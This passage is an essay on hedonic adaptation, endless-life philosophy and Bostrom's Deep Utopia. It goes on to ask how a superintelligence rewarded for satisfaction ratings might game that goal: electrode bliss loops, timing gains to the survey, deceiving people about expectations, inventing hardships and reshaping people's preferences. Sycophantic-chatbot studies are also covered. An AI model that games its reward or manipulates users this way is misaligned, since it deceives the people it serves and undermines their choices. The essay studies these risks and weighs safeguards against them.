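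An estimate that Frederick and Loewenstein describe suggests how much this could matter. Bernard van Praag asked people which incomes they would call insufficient and which sufficient, and took the midpoint as their standard. In British data, the standard depended on last year's income with a weight of 0.16, this year's with 0.75 and next year's with 0.09. If conditions behave like income and rise by $g$ every year, this year's level exceeds the standard by

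$$0.16\,g - 0.09\,g = 0.07\,g$$

Keeping people one point ahead of their standard would then take a rise of about 14 points a year, twenty times as much as in the simple model. If next year's income counted for as much as last year's, a steady rise would bring no gain, and Frederick and Loewenstein think van Praag almost certainly underestimated how much future income counts. This calculation covers only people's standards, though, and someone can consider a new salary merely sufficient and still enjoy spending it.

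Some researchers also think that satisfaction depends on how fast things are improving. If so, steady improvement would please people at first, but they might get used to the rate of improvement as they do to the level of their conditions, and then only faster improvement would please them. Pauses would also be risky, as would reversals. Michal Strahilevitz and George Loewenstein proposed in 1998 that people adapt to improvements faster than to losses, so a society that lost one year's progress might lose more happiness than the progress had brought.

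### How complete adaptation seems to be

Sheldon and Lyubomirsky (2012) wrote that every published study of good changes had found fairly rapid and apparently complete adaptation. They acknowledged that there were few such studies, and that the most often cited was a 1978 interview study of 22 lottery winners. Zimmermann and Easterlin had already reported a lasting gain among Germans who moved in with a partner.

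Some findings from earlier sections give a rough value for $\lambda$, the share of the initial effect that later disappears in the model. A gain of 0.37 points that settles at 0.17 implies a $\lambda$ of about 0.54.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect | Implied $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage (Lucas and colleagues) | +0.23 points | -0.006 points | About 1 |
| First marriage, compared with years without a live-in partner (Zimmermann and Easterlin) | +0.37 points | +0.17 points | 0.54 |
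| Widowhood (Lucas and colleagues) | -0.86 points | -0.40 points | 0.53 |
| New house in a slum (Galiani and colleagues) | +0.48 standard deviations after 16 months | +0.25 after 24 months | 0.48 or more |
| Disability, British panel (Oswald and Powdthavee) | Full loss | 30% to 50% recovered | 0.3 to 0.5 |

These figures are probably too low in some cases. Nobody interviewed the slum families in their first weeks, when they may have been even happier, and their gain may have kept shrinking after two years. The later average for widowhood includes years when people were still recovering. The fitted curve starts about a point down and ends 0.15 down, which implies a figure of about 0.85. Scale shift would raise the figures for good changes, because people who had become stricter raters would seem to have adapted when they had not.

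The Swedish lottery winners are the best evidence that $\lambda$ is below 1 for money. Nobody measured their initial gain in satisfaction, so their $\lambda$ is unknown. But with complete adaptation and a half-life of one year, only about a millionth of that gain would be left after 20 years, too little for a survey to detect. The winners still had a detectable gain, although they spent the money slowly and so kept making small improvements to their lives. In the German trial of €1,200 a month, a substantial part of the gain outlasted the payments (Kasy and Lehner 2026), which also suggests that $\lambda$ is below 1. The main evidence against this is the American cash trial, but its recipients may not have stayed better off financially.

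Luhmann and Intelisano add that some studies found lasting gains in satisfaction after cosmetic surgery and after moves to a greener part of a city. The explanations for these gains are guesses. People choose surgery partly because a feature of their appearance keeps bothering them, so the benefit may be that something bad has stopped, which is more like the end of unemployment than gaining a luxury. The benefit of parks may last because they change from month to month, or because they are quiet.

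Ruut Veenhoven distinguishes fixed needs from changing standards, and holds that people do not adapt to the necessities of survival. In *Is Happiness Relative?* he argues that contentment is largely a matter of comparing life as it is with life as it should be, but that overall happiness also depends on how people feel, which depends on whether their basic needs are met. In the terms of the model, each condition would have its own $\lambda$, close to zero for company or freedom from pain and close to 1 for a smarter kitchen. The housing trial is evidence against a $\lambda$ near zero for shelter, but a planner would still do better to find the conditions with a low $\lambda$ and improve those first than to raise everything a little each year.

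A $\lambda$ of 1 for everything is therefore hard to defend. Values between about 0.5 and 0.9 seem plausible for many good changes. At 0.5, making people one point happier takes an improvement that is initially worth two points. At 0.9, it takes one initially worth ten, which may be more than anyone can add to an already comfortable life.

### Fun theory

Some writers have assumed that people will always want something new, and asked whether there is enough of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, asked this about minds that might live for millions of years and be able to redesign themselves. In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), he proposed that such a mind could have fun without end by solving new, complex problems that break down into smaller ones.

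Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. Working out how to solve it for the first time is a deep problem and a great pleasure. Solving another cube by the same method is relaxing but much less fun, so the solver needs a new game, such as looking at a cube scrambled with a few turns and working out how to reverse exactly those turns. More intelligent minds use up problems faster because they see when two problems are really the same. A person might find a four-dimensional version of the cube fascinating, while a more capable mind would feel it had already solved it. He answers that greater intelligence also opens up problems that a simpler mind can't understand. People get bored with puzzles that would occupy apes for years, but they have mathematics and chess instead. He guessed from this that the supply of fun grows exponentially with intelligence, but admitted he had no mathematical argument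 for it.

He also thought problems were not enough without feeling. A person enjoys the smell, taste and chewing of a meal, rather than just receiving a burst of pleasure in proportion to its calories. He wanted problem-solving to be enjoyable in the same way, with rewards for each part of the problem as well as for the answer, but he thought those rewards should never come from a small set of repeated patterns. Food eventually fails to meet that standard because there are only so many good meals.

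Yudkowsky found kindness a harder problem. In a perfectly safe world, nobody could save a spouse's life, and people could do little for each other that they couldn't do for themselves. He suggested that people could still help each other in games, such as by helping a loved one conquer a kingdom in an online world. But this would be real help only if the loved one would be unhappy to fail. So either some unhappiness would have to remain, which he called "managed unhappiness", or people would have to change their emotions so that giving a great benefit felt as good as preventing a disaster. He did not settle on an answer.

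Yudkowsky replaced the essay with a series of posts on the website LessWrong in 2008 and 2009. In *High Challenge* he argues that making life easier does not always improve it, just as making a video game easier does not always make it better. He wants people to trade dull work for better work. In *Complex Novelty* he argues that learning is fun but nobody can have the same insight twice, so people may need to grow more intelligent over the years to keep finding new things. In *Continuous Improvement* he addresses the treadmill directly. He is wary of deleting adaptation, because that comes close to deleting boredom, and asks instead whether people could improve their lives fast enough to stay ahead of it. He concludes that if each improvement took exponentially more resources, a mind could last only a few thousand years, even with a galaxy's resources.

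The simple model is even less favorable to steady improvement. Suppose adaptation is complete with a half-life of one year, and each further point of improvement takes twice the resources of the one before. Staying a single point happier then takes about 0.69 doublings of resources a year. Going from the number of atoms in a human body (about $10^{28}$) to the number in the observable universe (about $10^{80}$) takes about 173 doublings, so one person would use up the universe in about 250 years. If adaptation were only 60% complete ($\lambda = 0.6$), that person would need two and a half doublings and could then stop. Endless improvement is therefore least practical when adaptation is complete, which is when people need it most.

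The evidence supports *Complex Novelty* better than *High Challenge*. In the experiment where a computer opponent secretly adjusted its play, difficulty did not significantly affect how much people enjoyed the game. Ed O'Brien found that people who repeated an experience kept noticing new details, especially when the experience was complex. Frederick and Loewenstein mention the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's older suggestion that repetition makes people like simple things less and complex things more. This would explain why people grow fonder of some unfamiliar music as they hear more of it, although Frederick and Loewenstein note that complexity is hard to define for a taste or a smell. None of this shows that people need an endless supply of new problems. Yudkowsky first says that his kind of fun is sufficient and that there may be others, but later calls emotional involvement in ever-new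 problems "necessary and sufficient" for fun that never runs out.

Samuel Gershman's 2025 model of how agents choose goals is formally similar to *Complex Novelty*. But if people resemble the version of the model in which a mastered goal keeps some of its appeal, they could return to old pleasures as well as look for new ones.

### Whether an endless life must become tedious

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that new pleasures would eventually run out for anyone. His 1973 essay *The Makropulos Case* is named after a Karel Čapek play about Elina Makropulos, whose father gave her an elixir of life. She stopped aging at 42 and is now 342. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything, and when she has the chance to take the elixir again, she refuses it and dies.

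Williams saw her boredom as unavoidable. People want some things, such as breakfast tomorrow, only on the assumption that they will be alive. Other desires, such as wanting to finish a book or see a daughter grow up, give them a reason to stay alive, and Williams called these categorical desires. A woman whose character stays the same has a limited number of them. Given endless time, she will fulfil or abandon each one, and everything that could happen to a person like her will have happened. If her character keeps changing, new desires can replace the old ones. But Williams argued that it is then unclear why she should now look forward to a future enjoyed by someone with quite different concerns.

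John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures. Some pleasures are self-exhausting. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove to herself that she can, for example, doesn't need to prove it again. But a person can keep enjoying good food, sex, music and meditation, provided that she doesn't have them constantly and that her life also contains other things.

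Whether Fischer is right depends on whether boredom wears off between one occasion and the next. Suppose the first cup of tea is worth one point, and each cup adds half a point of boredom, which is subtracted from the value of the next. If none of the boredom wears off, the third cup is worth nothing. If half of it wears off overnight, the boredom left before each daily cup levels off at half a point, so the cup stays worth half a point indefinitely. Drinking tea only every fourth day would make each cup almost as good as the first, but the daily drinker would still get about twice as much pleasure overall.

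Experiments have found both patterns. People did not tire of eating macaroni and cheese once a week, but they had hardly recovered from an overplayed song after three weeks. Most repeatable pleasures in ordinary life are well spaced, which favours Fischer. O'Brien also found that people underestimate how much they will enjoy a second visit or viewing, so philosophers who imagine the ten-thousandth concert may expect it to be worse than it would be.

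All of these experiments ended within weeks, and even panel studies follow people for only a few decades. A pleasure that recovers 99.9% of its strength each time could still be stale after ten thousand repetitions, and a five-week experiment would not detect the decline. Williams could also accept that the tea stays pleasant. He was asking what would give Elina a reason to go on, and it is possible to enjoy every cup and still have nothing to live for. Fischer thinks that enjoying life is reason enough. His view is easier to believe because people who retire by choice tend to be content, though many have fewer large projects than before. But most of them also have grandchildren they want to see grow up, which is the kind of desire Williams had in mind.

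Fischer needs less evidence than Williams, who argued that endless life must become tedious for beings like us. A single person who stayed interested would refute Williams. His example, Elina, is only one character in a play, and she had to hide her age and watch everyone she loved die. Her coldness may come as much from that as from running out of things to do.

### What would be left to do in Deep Utopia

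Fischer assumed a world much like this one, with mountains to climb and concerts to attend. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead imagines a world where technology has solved every practical problem, machines do everything better than people can, and people can change their surroundings, bodies and feelings as they like. Most other imagined utopias still have illness and shortages but manage them fairly. Bostrom asks what people in his utopia would do all day, and whether it would matter.

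Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes Bostrom's answers as a series for people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. Anyone who simply wants to feel good could have a machine adjust their brain. Those who think that would be cheating could devote themselves to art, with enough added understanding to appreciate works far beyond any that exist. If great art ran out, Bostrom suggests, they could slightly change their idea of what is interesting and find new distinctions to enjoy.

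Frederick and Loewenstein found little evidence that connoisseurs get more enjoyment overall. Trained tasters notice small merits that others miss, but they also notice small faults, and more wines fall short of their rising standards. People who kept refining their taste forever could end up always mildly disappointed, unless they could sharpen their perception without raising their standards.

Bostrom's more modest answer is that simple pleasures may last. Profound truths may run out after some decades of study, but the 162,330th cup of tea, on a 200th birthday, may be as good as one from a century earlier. This is Fischer's point about repeatable pleasures, and the evidence for it is fairly good over the periods studied so far. It also fits the model, because a pleasure that doesn't depend on comparison has a $\lambda$ of zero.

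For people who want drama and the chance of failure, Bostrom recommends games and sport. Climbers could still climb Everest, because teleporting to the top would be no more of an achievement than hiring a helicopter is today. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could predict from an athlete's genes and training plan exactly how much she would lift next year, the contest would reveal nothing new, and if people could choose their bodies, whoever had the best body would win.

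Chess is a partial test of this objection. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, and anyone can now look up the best move on a phone, but people still play and watch one another play. The reviewer's worry, though, is about predictability, and computers have not predicted who will win a game between two people. Predictability would probably spoil weightlifting sooner than football, where a gust of wind can change the result. Players might also agree not to ask for the forecast, as people avoid hearing the score of a match they have recorded.

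People who want their efforts to matter to somebody have a stricter standard still. Bostrom suggests that one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb makes a real difference. The reviewer finds this a little gimmicky and prefers the example of a World Cup team whose whole country wants it to win. Christopher Hsee's candy experiment suggests that a thin excuse can be enough to justify a short walk, but it may not be enough to justify years of effort. The work in Marienthal and the Rohingya camps was useful, or at least paid, and nobody has compared it with an equally sociable job that everyone knew to be pointless.

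Bostrom's last suggestion is ritual. A machine can't fast for someone, and if a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can do it. The reviewer objects that a perfectly informed society might discover which religion, if any, is true, and worship would then feel like a routine obligation. This would not trouble people who observe a ritual because their family always has. The Amish, who are satisfied with their lives on average, are some evidence that a life full of ritual and company can keep people satisfied, though they also have necessary work on their farms.

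The reviewer most liked Bostrom's passing suggestion to set aside areas where the machines would not help. A climber who fell into a crevasse there would really die. This raises the awkward questions of what to do if an injured climber changes his mind and shouts for help, and whether people should be free to give up the option of rescue beforehand. Some people might want to live in such a place permanently, growing their own corn and going hungry when the crop failed.

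Hardship of this kind might make a person's ordinary life feel better afterwards by contrast, but in the simple model this gain is never more than the happiness lost during the hardship. Suppose Ruth, fully used to her new flat, goes back to the damp one for a year and then returns. If adaptation is complete, the extra pleasure after she returns equals the happiness she lost while she was away. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, she also loses 40% of the difference between the two flats for every year she spends in the damp one, and never gets it back. People would need some other reason to go and live without the machines, such as wanting the climb to be real.

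## What would happen if a superintelligence set out to make people lastingly happy?

The places without machines that Bostrom suggests in *Deep Utopia* would exist because people had asked for them. A superintelligence trying to make people happy might rearrange their lives without asking, in ways that depended on what its designers counted as success. For example, they might ask everyone once a year to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and reward the machine for raising the average.

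In an earlier book, *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the problem with such a plan perverse instantiation, in which a machine achieves exactly the goal its designers wrote down, but in a way they would never have accepted. John Danaher, commenting on the book for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, retells Bostrom's example of a machine designed to make people smile. It paralyses their faces into a permanent grin. If the designers forbid it to touch facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. A machine designed to make people happy could put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains and keep them in a "bliss loop".

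A superintelligence would know that its designers didn't mean for it to make people happy by putting electrodes in their brains. But *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains that knowing what they meant would not change the goal they had given it. The fault might also stay hidden for years. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the same book, describes a machine whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it gives helpful answers, has a delightful personality and earns money, and it gets better at this as it becomes more capable. Eventually it is capable enough to work out that electrodes would be more reliable.

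Asking for less might not help. If the designers told the machine to stop once the average reached 8, it could never be completely certain that the average was 8, and Bostrom argues that such a machine would keep using resources to make sure. Danaher is unsure how seriously to take possibilities this remote. But a machine could raise survey scores without electrodes by changing what people are used to, what they expect and whom they compare themselves with, since their ratings depend partly on all of these.

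### Better conditions, now or later

The obvious way to start is to improve the conditions people live in, which they would welcome. The evidence suggests that this would make them lastingly but modestly more satisfied, and would help most where it ended a daily trouble such as unemployment or loneliness. But a machine rewarded only for satisfaction ratings would gain nothing from benefits that people have stopped noticing, such as the lower rate of diarrhoea among children in the TECHO houses. It might repaint every kitchen the week before the survey and leave the old water pipes alone, even though anyone who knew this would prefer new pipes. Because the dead do not answer surveys, preventing deaths would raise the average rating mainly by sparing other people grief.

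The machine could also control when improvements arrive. In the model from the last section, 60% of each gain fades, with a half-life of one year. Suppose the machine could improve everyone's conditions by 10 points, and the survey takes place each year just after any new improvement.

| When the improvements arrive | Gain in the tenth survey | Gains added up over ten surveys |
|---|---|---|
| All before the first survey | 4.0 | 52 |
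| One point before each survey | 5.2 | 33 |
| All before the tenth survey | 10.0 | 10 |

If the designers looked only at the tenth survey, the machine would score highest by waiting nine years to act. If they rewarded it for every year in which ratings rose, it would hand out one point a year, because ratings fall every year after a single big improvement. Adding up all the surveys favours giving people everything at once. But if gains faded completely, the total would be 20 for immediate release and 18 for gradual release, so holding improvements back would lower the total only slightly.

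Few people would agree to wait for improvements. A woman with arthritis would be furious to learn that the superintelligence had found a cure and was saving it for a better moment. People do accept pacing in small things, such as weekly television series, and some might ask for their luxuries in instalments. But the superintelligence could not release improvements slowly while being open about what it was holding back, because people would start comparing their lives with the ones they could be having.

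### Variety, expectations and comparison

Varying and interrupting people's pleasures would probably do less, since there is little evidence that the effects last. A more serious problem is that the superintelligence might choose when to measure people's happiness. It could then take their pleasures away for most of the year and return them in time for the survey. Most people would happily let a machine vary their meals and music, even without knowing what came next, but they would probably want to be able to stop it.

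Lowering expectations is even easier. Gamblers in the laboratory felt better about a win when they had expected less, so a machine that knew a repair would take five days could tell Ruth ten. She would be delighted the first time, but by the fourth repair she would be halving whatever it told her, and it would have to say twenty. Asking her to agree to this in advance would spoil it, because she would correct for the exaggeration once she knew. The machine could do more harm by discouraging her about things that depend on her own efforts, because someone who believes she will never play the piano well is easy to please but unlikely to practise.

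The machine could also influence whom people compare themselves with. It could make each person believe they had got ahead of their neighbours, perhaps by showing them pictures of worse homes or inventing a neighbour who was struggling. This would probably stop working if people were told about it.

Comparison can also make people less satisfied when an AI raises the standard. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans, who were randomly assigned either to discuss personal dilemmas twelve times with a chatbot that flattered them, stayed neutral or challenged them, or to have no conversations. The flattered group rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, although they spent about as much time with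 other people. The neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, while in the flattered group the gap was 0.13 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues think that friends and relatives seemed worse by comparison because they need things explained to them and sometimes disagree. The effect is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the explanation is less certain than the effect because nobody randomly assigned people to feel more or less understood. But it suggests that a helpful superintelligence could do harm without deceiving anyone. If it understood Ruth better than any of her friends do, they might seem slow and inattentive to her.

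### Invented difficulties and altered brains

Real difficulties are hard to provide in a world where machines do everything better. The job experiments suggest that people benefit more from being active and useful than from difficulty itself, so the machine might create things that need doing. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, shows where this could lead. He compares a superintelligence that serves humans to humans who serve ants and get deep satisfaction from spearing the anteaters that threaten a colony. These humans breed anteaters on enormous farms and drop them beside the colonies so that they have more to kill, even though the anteaters sometimes eat many ants first.

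In the story, the satisfaction belongs to the helpers. A machine rewarded for people's own satisfaction at overcoming danger might do something similar, such as breeding pests for gardeners to defeat or starting fires for volunteer firefighters to put out. People accept invented difficulty when they know about it, as chess players do, but they would hardly accept these pests and fires. Milder inventions are harder to judge. Suppose the machine gave Ruth a round delivering meals to housebound neighbours, and she found out that a drone could have done it. She might feel foolish, or she might decide that the neighbours liked her company and carry on.

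The machine could also leave people's circumstances alone and raise their set points with drugs, genetic changes or electrodes. Twin studies suggest that inherited temperament accounts for a good part of the lasting differences in well-being, so the effect might be large, but they do not show that a healthy person's usual level can be raised safely and permanently. Rayo and Becker's theory is somewhat encouraging because it implies that people could feel better on average and still choose well. Constant bliss would not allow this, since someone who feels the same whatever happens has no reason to leave a burning house. A machine rewarded only for high happiness ratings would have no reason to prefer a higher set point to constant bliss, which may be easier to produce. Many people already take medicine for depression, and many others would probably accept a higher set point if they could try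 it and go back. Far fewer would accept constant bliss from electrodes, and once the current was on, their wish to continue would be poor evidence that they had been right to start.

### Four weeks with an AI that seeks a relationship

No one has yet given a powerful machine charge of people's happiness, and the closest experiment is much more modest. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They changed the chatbot's manner by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal calculations. Adding the vector in one direction made the chatbot warm, humorous and keen to form a bond, while adding it in the other direction made it cold and formal. They randomly assigned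 each person to one of five vector strengths and to one of two topics, either emotional and personal matters or British politics.

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen by about 0.17 points per conversation, as habituation would predict, while ratings of the cold versions had risen by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time. People found both versions about equally helpful throughout.

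Meanwhile, participants grew more attached to the chatbot. Each Friday, they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. People with a warm version averaged 6 points higher than those with a cold one, and their sadness rose faster over the month. Most of the rise came in the last week, when everybody was about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may be ordinary regret at something ending. People also felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, especially by the warm versions, so an improving relationship does not explain their growing attachment. Those with a warm version also became more inclined to seek out AI companionship in future.

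Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting without liking, and classify 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. About a quarter of people would fall into this group if both trends were random, so the comparison between versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern.

The warm versions made people feel slightly better straight after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. By the end, people with warm and cold versions did not differ measurably on questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being, and the researchers can rule out a gain in emotional health of more than 0.05 standard deviations. People who had discussed their personal lives during the month ended up very slightly worse off than those who had argued about politics.

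The chatbot was much weaker than the best AI systems even at the time, and the researchers paid people to keep coming back, so participants who had tired of it mostly went on using it. A chatbot is also only a small part of anyone's circumstances. Still, developers usually train chatbots on what people prefer within a single conversation, which is when the warm versions looked best, and those first ratings overstated lasting approval. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found that first impressions are unstable. In that study, 110 users of AI companions talked once a week to a plain new chatbot, and from the third week on their views of it moved towards their views of their own companions.

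### People who are satisfied with too little

People also get used to bad conditions, so those who report being satisfied may still be deprived. In the TECHO trial, about half of the families who were not selected by lottery to receive a house were satisfied with their lives at the later interview, though most of them still had dirt floors and leaking roofs. A superintelligence that helped the least satisfied people first might pass over these families in favor of rich people who were less satisfied.

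Philosophers call the underlying problem adaptive preferences, meaning desires that people have adjusted to fit what they can get. Ingrid Robeyns sets out the debate in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Jon Elster's 1983 version is named after the fox who cannot reach the grapes and tells himself they are sour. Elster describes an unconscious process that relieves the pain of wanting something out of reach. The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with the result. He argued that happiness is a bad measure of how well a person's life is going, because someone who is underfed, ill and homeless may still rate high on it after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies". The philosopher Martha Nussbaum writes about people who do not want basic goods because injustice, ignorance or habit has shaped their desires.

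Lowering an ambition can be sensible, as when a man who loses the use of his legs takes up Scrabble in place of tennis. Serene Khader's 2011 definition of adaptive preferences excludes his case. She counts a preference as adaptive only if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for their flourishing, and would not have formed in good conditions. If a girl says that school is not for her, in a village where no girl has ever gone, her preference probably meets all three conditions. A superintelligence rewarded for satisfaction could leave her as she is, and it would score well by teaching other girls to feel the same, which would cost less than building schools.

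It is unclear how common such cases are. Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's study of British people born in 1970, which found that sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education were much less likely to do so if they had grown up with disadvantage. This suggests that past hardship shapes people's choices even when they have options, although the teenagers may also have needed the wages. David Clark, reviewing research on poor countries, found only limited support for the idea that people adapt to deprivation. Studies of disability and unemployment also suggest that adaptation is limited, since both lower satisfaction for years. A satisfaction score would therefore capture much of people's misery but understate some of it.

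### The charge of paternalism

If bad conditions can shape what people say they want, somebody has to decide which wishes to discount. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, objects to this as paternalism in *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* argues more carefully that some philosophers deal with adaptation by counting only the desires that pass a stricter test, which encourages policies that override what people actually want.

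Khader accepts that outsiders often misjudge which wishes are adapted. They may blame a woman's psychology when she stays at home because there is no bus. They may overlook a trade-off, as when a woman goes hungry to pay for her daughter's schooling, or fail to recognise a good life in a culture they don't know. A superintelligence would make fewer factual mistakes, but it could act on its diagnosis for everyone at once. Dismissing adapted wishes altogether is also risky, and Breakey observes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few writers on the subject want to do so.

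Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy, and she defends a list of things that every person should be able to do. Many women have not wanted some of these things. Nussbaum replies that the political goal is to enable people to do them without forcing them to. A government following her would build a school and let each girl decide whether to attend.

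Robeyns objects that a girl with adapted wishes may believe the school isn't meant for her, and her staying away will look like a free choice. Sen's remedy is public discussion, though people who have learned to expect little may not think to ask for much. Both remedies are incomplete, but they suit a superintelligence better than a poor government, because a superintelligence would have the resources to keep every offer open. A family content with its dirt floor could turn down the dry house this year and accept it ten years later.

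### Choosing something other than happiness

Even without adaptation, people do not always choose what they think would make them happiest. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that most people would refuse to plug into a machine that could give them any experience they wanted, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they had done them.

In a 2012 study of more ordinary choices, the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and two colleagues asked people which of two options they would choose and which would make them happier. One pair was a well-paid job that leaves little time for sleep and a worse-paid one that leaves plenty. The two answers matched roughly five times in six. When they differed, people's choices often followed other things they cared about, including a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. The choices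 were hypothetical, and people can be wrong about what will make them happy. Still, happiness seems to be a good first guess at what someone wants, but a machine that considered only happiness would overrule people in about one case in six.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts a harder case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, and his AI assistant could motivate him to, but if he became a poet he would come to dislike the life. An assistant that aimed at his satisfaction would not encourage him, while one that served his present ambition would lead him into a life he disliked to fulfil a wish he no longer had.

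### Judging the machine over a longer time

If first reactions mislead, one remedy is to ask people again later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that AI companies offer at least one optional mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. With users' permission, the company would ask days or weeks later whether they had regrets or had made progress towards their goals. One reason for the proposal is that people habituate, so a momentary lift may not last. Their example is someone who keeps asking a chatbot about ambiguous signals from a person they are attracted to. Each soothing answer is reasonable, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation.

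The experiment with relationship-seeking chatbots supports this, since a four-week test produced a different result from a one-day test. However, later answers are fewer and noisier, it is hard to tell which of a hundred conversations caused a regret, and following people for months threatens their privacy. Anderson and colleagues accept these problems but reply that companies already optimise for engagement, which also shapes people's lives without anyone checking it. The wait would be far longer for housing or income than for a chatbot, because the TECHO gains were still shrinking after more than a year.

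A worse problem is that a longer horizon gives the machine more time to benefit from changing people. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If an AI shows him some anyway, he rates the experience at −100, but he comes to believe them and rates each later dose at +100. The AI gains nothing over two rounds, 100 over three, and 5,000 over a year of weekly rounds. A shorter horizon removes this incentive but creates others, such as showing clickbait, which is rewarded immediately and loses people's trust only later. Similarly, a machine maximizing satisfaction over fifty years would gain by spending the first few making people easy to please.

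### Using several measures

A second safeguard is to score the machine on more than satisfaction. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI should support human flourishing, which they take to include physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. If the designers counted children's illnesses, the water pipes would matter again. Counting hours of sleep and time with friends would make it harder for the machine to succeed by changing what people mean by an 8. Anderson and colleagues would also set firm limits on some behaviour, such as manipulation, so that gains elsewhere could not make up for it.

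If several measures of wellbeing are combined, somebody still has to decide how much a year of good health is worth in points of satisfaction, and a capable machine would concentrate on whichever measure was easiest to raise. Leaving out something people value could be disastrous. IEET quotes Yudkowsky's example of an alien species that shares nearly all human values but is much less prone to boredom, and so might devote most of its computing power to replaying one perfect experience with slightly different colours each time. A designer who treated adaptation purely as a defect and removed it could produce a similar result. Adding measures also adds disputes about what a good life is. A hermit, for example, would score badly on close relationships but might not want the machine to change that.

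### Leaving the choice with people

That is a reason to let people decide for themselves. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which someone authorises an AI to hold them to their own long-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which others set those goals. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting users choose the AI's role, such as simply doing what they ask or challenging them, and letting them overrule it or change its role at any time. Ruth could then ask for surprises, or for her luxuries in instalments, and stop whenever she liked.

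People may not choose what is good for them, though. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% preferred to continue with the flattering one. They mostly said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. They chose after three short exchanges with each chatbot, and the month-long experiment suggests that they might choose differently after several weeks. It would make sense to ask people again later, although defaults and labels would still steer them, as Anderson and colleagues admit.

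It is also unclear whether a person's earlier or later choice counts when they change. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order a burger. They compare eight rules for such cases and find a flaw in each. The table lists five of the rules.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
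| The person at each moment | The AI gains by making them easier to please |
| The person at the end | The AI gains from any influence that leaves them approving |
| The person at the start | The AI can hold them to wishes they would have outgrown |
| The person they would have become without the AI | The AI cannot help them become wiser than that |
| Every version of the person, all of whom must find the AI at least as good as no AI | Often the AI may do nothing at all |

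The last rule comes closest to full consent, but it can be too cautious. Carroll and colleagues are still fairly hopeful, because people manage to help friends and children whose wishes change, even though they have no theory of how to do it.

But parents and friends can usually explain what they are doing. Conitzer doubts that a superintelligence always could. His ants would object to the anteater farms if they understood them, but no one could explain the farms to them. Ruth can judge whether she wants a monthly surprise, but she may be unable to judge a change to her brain that would give her feelings no one has ever had. Conitzer considers letting the human helpers work out what the ants would want if they did understand, and imagines a council arguing over whether ants would like to travel near the speed of light. He also considers forbidding the helpers to do anything the ants could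 not recognise. In that story, when a fungus reaches the colonies, the humans are allowed to lead infected ants away but not to develop a treatment, and many of the colonies die.
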